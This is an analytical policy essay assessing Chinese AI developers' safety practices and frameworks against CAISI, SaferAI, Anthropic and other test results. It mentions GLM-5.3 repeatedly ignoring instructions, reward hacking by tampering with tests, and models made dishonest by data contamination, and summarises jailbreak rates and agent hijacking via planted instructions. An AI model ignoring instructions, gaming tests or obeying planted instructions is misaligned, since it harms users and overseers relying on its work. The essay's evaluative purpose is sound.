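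Z.ai had disclosed less about GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined that model in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or agent security. The GLM-5.3 card reports hacking scores, but presents them as achievements, next to the coding scores. It has nothing on how often the model refuses harmful requests or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

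Western testing has its own weaknesses. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai and xAI had joined the leading three developers in sharing more about how they assess risk. Its reviewers still found evaluations narrow across the industry and outside reviews "far from independent".

Chinese state testers haven't published all their results, and those they have released aren't reassuring. In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, graded the safety and security of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate when testers tried to induce it.

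CAICT graded no American models in that exercise, so its results can't show whether Chinese safeguards are weaker. But they do count against the idea that the unpublished record is mostly favorable, since 11 of the 15 models were rated medium-risk or worse. Keeping most of the detailed results anonymous also hides companies' poor results as well as their good ones.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against the yellow and red lines in its own framework, in areas such as hacking, deception and self-replication. In the first round, no model crossed a red line. A later round found that contaminating 1–5% of a model's data could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. These tests cover frontier models in general and show what they can do and how they tend to behave. They don't show how Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud responds to a worrying result.

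### Refusing harmful requests

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most detailed independent test of a Chinese model's safeguards. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and compared it with American and other Chinese models.

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most | No overall ranking given |
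| 10 tasks in building a working software exploit | Never refused | No overall ranking given |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered many | Answered far more than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models |
| Publicly known attacks that try to hijack an AI agent | Never hijacked | Probably more robust than other open-weight models |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Held out for a while | Better than other open-weight models, worse than closed American ones |

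(An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Hijacking means planting instructions in the material it reads so that it works for an attacker.)

GLM-5.2 clearly has safeguards. Z.ai must have trained it to refuse some requests, despite having no published framework. But the refusals depended heavily on how openly malicious a request was. The model may refuse to help with an attack but produce an exploit for someone who doesn't state a bad purpose.

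That probably explains why another tester judged the model more harshly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, the non-profit that also scores frameworks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. However, a model that refuses every exploit task is also less useful to people who defend networks.

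The other Chinese models in CAISI's comparison, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, answered sensitive biology questions more often than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI had already found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

Moonshot AI is another Chinese developer without a framework. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The institutes ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so this test can't show which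 country's models refuse more.

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 have a different problem. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers run, but it tested the Chinese models as bare downloads, not through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services. A filter on Z.ai's servers could block requests that GLM-5.2 itself would answer, and CAISI would have missed it. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from testing only the American models with their developers' filters.

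### Resistance to people who want to misuse a model

CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 moderately robust against publicly available jailbreaks. Even the most effective of 30 jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might gain little.

GLM-5.3 did much worse in a test by Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose both the attacks and the comparison, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But its conclusion fits SaferAI's finding about the previous model, GLM-5.2. A similar weakness is more serious in GLM-5.3 because it is better at hacking.

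The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Unlike helping a criminal, this kind of failure can cause trouble for an honest user too.

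Evidence from inside China also puts some American models ahead. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* gives results from the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. On a 100-point measure of safeguards, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 across all the tests. Google's models didn't, even though Google DeepMind had a safety framework.

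In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had since improved, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because a risk index can rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't got worse.

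There is less evidence about Alibaba Cloud. None of the British or American government tests described here focused on Qwen. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text, a score of only 45% on a test of social bias. Most of the models in that comparison did well at refusing plainly harmful requests. The bias test does not measure risks from cyberattacks or weapons, which are the main concern of safety frameworks.

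### Safeguards adopted without a framework

The launch of GLM-5.3 is the best example of a Chinese company restricting a model for safety reasons without a published rule requiring it. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted to use that time to test and strengthen its controls.

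Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai also said it would reserve sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

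These are the kinds of measures a framework would call for when a model crosses a threshold. Z.ai noticed a dangerous capability, added protections and delayed the release, so a company can do this without a framework. But the announcement doesn't show how well the measures worked. Anthropic tested the model about six weeks later and concluded that Z.ai had released it without "meaningful safeguards".

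Z.ai's decisions were also hard to predict. On 27 August it released a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). People had already been testing it anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. Z.ai may have had good reason to think Flash was less dangerous, but nobody outside the company could check.

Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Moonshot was also curbing Kimi's use for cyber offence. The British and American institutes had tested Kimi K3 about three months earlier, so their results don't show whether the curbs work. The order of events suggests that a company can tighten its safeguards after release without having promised to, although curbs on an online service don't affect copies people have already downloaded.

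DeepSeek has also worked on a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a good score in training by cheating, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the software it was asked to fix. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing this behaviour in AI agents. The work could make models more honest and easier to control, so a fair account of DeepSeek's safety efforts should include it, but it wouldn't stop a cooperative model from helping a criminal.

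These examples show that the companies' practices can improve faster than their documents. But they all became public after the June cutoff, so they can't show that the Summer 2026 reviewers overlooked good safeguards.

### Why open weights matter

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can remove the safety controls from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 after downloading it. The filters on Z.ai's servers don't come with the download.

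This affects the four kinds of evidence differently:

| Kind of safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Still useful, because it can stop or delay the release |
| Refusals trained into the model | Come with the download, but users can remove them |
| Filters and misuse monitoring | Protect only the developer's own service |
| Limits on who gets access | End for anything the downloaded model can do |

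CAISI warned that its results for GLM-5.2 were a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only what people could achieve through prompts. Even a perfect refusal score wouldn't have shown that the weights were safe to publish. Z.ai's hidden filters might make its website as safe as a competitor's, but they offer no protection against someone who runs the model elsewhere.

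Many people do use the downloads. Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Some of those were probably automated or repeat downloads, so the number of users is unknown.

Anthropic can keep tighter control of its models because it doesn't give customers the weights. Baptista and Chen reported that it offered Mythos, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Anthropic can continue that restriction indefinitely. Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders a short head start, after which the company could no longer choose who used the model.

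Open weights also have safety benefits. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without going through Z.ai. Defenders can use the same hacking skills to find and fix flaws, and Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3's abilities could help people secure their systems.

The Chinese models were also less capable at hacking than the best American ones. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building an exploit. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 never achieved in 41 tasks and the strongest models achieved in 20 on average. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 78% for Mythos 5. A weaker model with poor safeguards may do less damage than a stronger one whose safeguards fail, but a grade for safety practice should still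 reflect the poor safeguards.

A company that releases open weights has full control of a model only until it publishes them, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy reflects this. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open release"), DeepSeek must test every model it plans to release openly, in all four of its risk areas and without the filters that protect the online service. If DeepSeek follows the policy, its tests will match the conditions in which outsiders use its open models.

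### What the Current Harms grades add

The AI Safety Index itself provides the best evidence that missing frameworks make Chinese companies look worse than they are. In Summer 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for Current Harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which got a C. That domain doesn't cover frameworks, and its benchmark results don't depend on what a company chooses to publish.

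If domain letters round down, as they did in Winter 2025, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were less than 0.6 grade points behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Current Harms, but between 1 and 2 points behind them in Safety Frameworks. An index that graded only Current Harms would have put the two Chinese companies close to two of the leading three, though still at least 0.7 points below Anthropic, which got a B-.

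These grades are consistent with the finding that Z.ai's models give away too much about biology and hacking, because Current Harms mostly covers other areas, such as privacy and military use. A company can therefore make up for weak safeguards with better results in those areas. For example, a model might treat users well and resist ordinary abuse but still give substantial help to someone building an exploit.

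DeepSeek got a D- for Current Harms, at least a full grade point below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This fits CAISI's findings and makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek's overall grade was low mainly because of missing documents. That argument is stronger for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but only for everyday harms.

### What outsiders cannot see

A company's online service could have much better protection than its downloadable model. Outsiders can send test requests to the service, but they can't see how many real attacks its filters stop, how often staff investigate suspicious accounts, or what staff do about them. They also can't see unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities, such as those DeepSeek reportedly ran in 2025, or releases that a company quietly delayed.

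The leading three also keep much of their safety work private, so a fair comparison can't assume that hidden work exists only in China. The companies differ in how much they have made public for others to check.

Chinese regulators may know more, but the rules don't guarantee that the relevant tests took place. ChinAI describes an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, about how China regulates frontier AI. The rules don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

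Hidden safeguards could matter most for Alibaba Cloud, because few outsiders have tested its models for dangerous capabilities and it didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Testers could learn a lot about Z.ai's and DeepSeek's safeguards by repeating CAISI's biology and exploit tests on the companies' own services with every filter switched on. If the models refused as often as Claude and GPT do, the companies could reasonably argue that their online services deserve better grades, although their open weights would remain just as easy to misuse.

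## Is a published framework a fair thing to grade?

It is fair to grade a published framework as a promise, but a framework is weak evidence of how safely a company behaves. Lawmakers have begun to require frameworks, which strengthens the case for grading them, though the leading developers have weakened that case by loosening the promises in theirs. Chinese companies can reasonably complain that the AI Safety Index rewards an American habit of publishing voluntary commitments. But Chinese rules have no substitute for capability thresholds, the most important part of a framework.

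### What a stated rule makes possible

A company that has spent heavily on a new model can always find a reason to release it. If it has already published which test result would stop the release, outsiders have a chance of noticing whether it keeps, breaks or changes that rule. Z.ai had published no such rule, so nobody could judge its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 against one.

Anthropic's policy, by contrast, gives outsiders something to check. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and in August 2026 the company reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could dispute this only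 because Anthropic had set a threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of the report expressed less certainty than the public one, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research, a change its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among those made since the previous report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models under review. An update doesn't necessarily weaken a policy, but a grader who wants to know whether a company keeps its rules has to track each version.

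### Laws that require a framework

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

| Rule | Main requirement | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework | In force |
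| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must adopt a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must write a framework and share it with the EU's AI Office | Open for signature since 2025, and voluntary |

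The three state laws are similar. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, all three also require developers to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to state regulators. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only Illinois requires an outside audit of whether the developer complies. The fines are small for companies of this size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they are capped at $1 million per violation in California, and in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

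It is unclear whether these laws apply to Chinese developers. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, wherever they are based. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the RAISE Act covers only models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Alibaba's revenue is well above $500 million, but Z.ai and DeepSeek are much smaller and may fall short of that. It hasn't been publicly established whether any of the three has trained a model above the computing threshold. New York might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

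The EU's AI Act similarly applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and it places extra duties on the most powerful models. A company can show that it complies with those duties by signing the code, but if it doesn't sign, it must show compliance another way.

DeepSeek may have had the code in mind when it wrote its December 2026 policy. The code names four risks that signatories must always consider: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The policy's four risk areas are almost the same, and its title uses the European term "systemic risk". The resemblance might be a coincidence, since many frameworks cover similar dangers.

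The code also complicates the case for grading public documents. It asks signatories to give their full framework to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. A European developer could therefore satisfy its regulator and still leave the index's reviewers with nothing to grade. A Chinese company might complain of much the same problem.

The state laws may not last in their current form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would override significant parts of state law. For now, though, the index can cite a duty that elected legislatures chose, not just its own idea of good practice.

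### Promises that companies can rewrite

A framework is only as useful as its commitments, and SaferAI found many vague ones. Even the best framework in its 2025 study earned about a third of the possible marks. Several companies have since withdrawn some of their clearest promises, which is a larger problem.

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that unilateral promise in 2026. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

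The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw the same retreat at three other companies. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has also backed away from pausing. One reviewer warned that if each company relaxes its rules whenever a competitor does, all of them will end up with weaker rules.

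Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company would do little if its competitors overtook it. But competition existed in 2023, and earlier versions of the policy already allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A promise that depends on competitors' behaviour is least reliable when competition is most intense, which is when the public most needs it.

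Legal duties can also encourage companies to promise less, because if a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer for the developer than a precise one. Anthropic now has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the second document is weaker and contains no binding commitments about models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. The compliance document does define large-scale harm precisely, as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

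The Future of Life Institute itself calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It reached that view by comparing what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said with how their companies behaved. It also admits that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The Safety Frameworks grade still has some value, but these limits are a good reason not to treat a B- there as proof that a company's actual safety practice deserves a B-.

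The strongest evidence on this point is METR's review of a different part of Anthropic's August report, on whether its models might act against human wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

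A framework is supposed to demand stronger protection only as models become more dangerous, so limited capability isn't a failure of the framework. The doubt about detection is more serious, because a threshold protects nobody if the company can't tell when a model has crossed it. That doubt concerns Anthropic, which has the highest-graded framework in the index. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

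Companies can also act more cautiously than their published frameworks suggest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in September to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. A reviewer reading their weakened pause promises in June might not have expected that, though the slowdowns are self-reported.

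Mistral also objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba could argue the same. The argument may apply to some parts of the index, but it's a poor reason not to grade frameworks. A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so a rule about when to publish matters more for an open-weight company than for a closed one.

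Critics might also suspect the graders of bias. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share that concern. The panel may well value frameworks more than other experts would, but it gave no company's framework a grade above B- and harshly criticised the leading companies' retreat.

### The complaint about China

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that countries are hard to compare. It says it is "not obvious" whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China. It adds that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect something different from them.

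Since Winter 2025 the institute has tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. The Summer 2026 summary shows that the binding rules can be harsher than anything in the American state laws. Companies can face fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or revoke a licence. A Chinese developer therefore risks more from its regulator than Anthropic does from breaking its own policy. Chinese regulators also refer to nominally voluntary standards when they judge whether a company has met its binding duties.

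The usual reply is that Chinese rules mostly address content and set no thresholds for extreme risks. The summary supports much of this, saying that no binding national rule and no national standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or defines how to assess them. Shanghai and Shenzhen require advance assessments of high-risk systems, but the institute says their rules don't directly apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Local AI rules elsewhere mainly promote the industry, and a company that ignores them is more likely to lose a subsidy than to be fined.

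But the reply is wrong if it means that Chinese standards ignore extreme risks. Elsewhere in the same document, the institute cites a recommended national standard on risk management whose appendix lists loss of control and the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that followed the standard would have to look for such risks and work out their possible consequences, but it wouldn't have to say which test result would stop a release.

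So the reply is right about thresholds but wrong about risk identification. A company that could show it followed the standard would deserve some credit for identifying and managing risks, and none for thresholds, because neither the company nor the state would have set any. The difference from Western companies is smaller than it looks, however, since reviewers complain that Western thresholds are rarely quantitative.

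The institute says the Chinese ratings largely reflect local regulation and not "independent safety leadership", which could mean that the companies earned most of their few marks by obeying the law. The grades give that reading some support, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best in Current Harms, which covers matters that Chinese law regulates, such as privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. If that reading is right, the law explains the marks they got, and a framework could have earned them more.

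The remark could also mean that Chinese regulation holds the grades down, because companies are used to reporting to officials rather than to the public. The lack of published frameworks and the lack of published test results would then have the same cause. That would weaken the strong form of the missing-framework explanation, because a company that published a framework wouldn't necessarily start publishing its test results.

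On either reading, the institute should apply the same standard to American companies. It says itself that Western developers published and updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. If obeying Chinese law shows no "independent safety leadership", publishing a framework because California law requires it doesn't show much either.

### Three other ways to grade

Graders could score whether a framework exists separately from how good it is, give credit for equivalent legal duties, or ask for evidence that the company applied its thresholds. The table shows how versions of the first two options would have changed the Winter 2025 overall scores.

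| Method | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Gap to the leading three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Note whether a framework exists, and grade quality only if it does | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Half the domain for existence, half for quality | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.52 |
| Credit for legal duties, but none for thresholds | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

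The second row averages only five domains for the Chinese companies and puts "no framework published" next to the score. This avoids treating a missing document as a badly written one, and it shrinks the gap by about 6%. But it can also reward a company for withdrawing its framework. Anthropic's framework had the highest grade of any in the index, 2.65, but Anthropic averaged 2.68 in the other five domains, so it could have raised its overall score slightly by withdrawing the framework.

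Awarding points for having a framework removes that incentive but rewards companies regardless of the framework's quality. In the third row, any published framework earns 4.3 for half the domain, and the existing domain score counts for the other half. This widens the gap by about 15%. DeepSeek would have gained 0.36 points overall by publishing any framework, even one that reviewers thought was no better than the industry pledge it had already signed.

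The fourth row assumes that reviewers give a C for risk identification, risk treatment and governance based on Chinese legal duties, and zero for risk analysis and evaluation, the indicator that covers thresholds. These grades average 1.5, the same as xAI's framework got, and shrink the gap by 11%. The C is a generous guess, because a legal duty doesn't prove that a company complied. Since the three companies have the same national duties, this method would also give a careful company the same credit as a careless one. To be consistent, reviewers would have to credit Mistral for its duties under European law too.

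Asking for evidence would change the grades most, though the published scores don't show by how much. Reviewers would look for the threshold a company had set, its model's result, and what the company then did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish some of this for their flagship models. xAI would probably lose marks, since it didn't assign Grok 4.1 to a risk tier in the model card.

Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai would have the best case in a future edition, because it restricted GLM-5.3 after seeing how good the model was at hacking. It would still lose marks because it had no threshold and Anthropic's testers easily got past the model's protections. DeepSeek has published its tiers and commissioned an outside assessment, but it would have to show a release decision made under the new policy. Alibaba Cloud has published little that would count.

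Such evidence is hard to get. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature when companies don't make standardised, verifiable claims and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Access is improving at Anthropic, at least. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026; roughly, "Anthropic gives six METR evaluators staff-level access") reports that in October the company gave the six nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over the risk analysis they published. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Illinois's audits may produce more evidence from 2028, but an audit against a weak framework can only show that the company followed that framework.

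Without that level of access, an index could still start by asking each company to publish, for its current flagship model, what it tested, what result would have stopped the release, and what it decided. The institute would have to avoid rewarding the same tests twice, because Risk Assessment already covers them. A Chinese company could answer all three questions without copying the format of a Western framework. Long frameworks that left them unanswered would earn little credit, even for Western companies.
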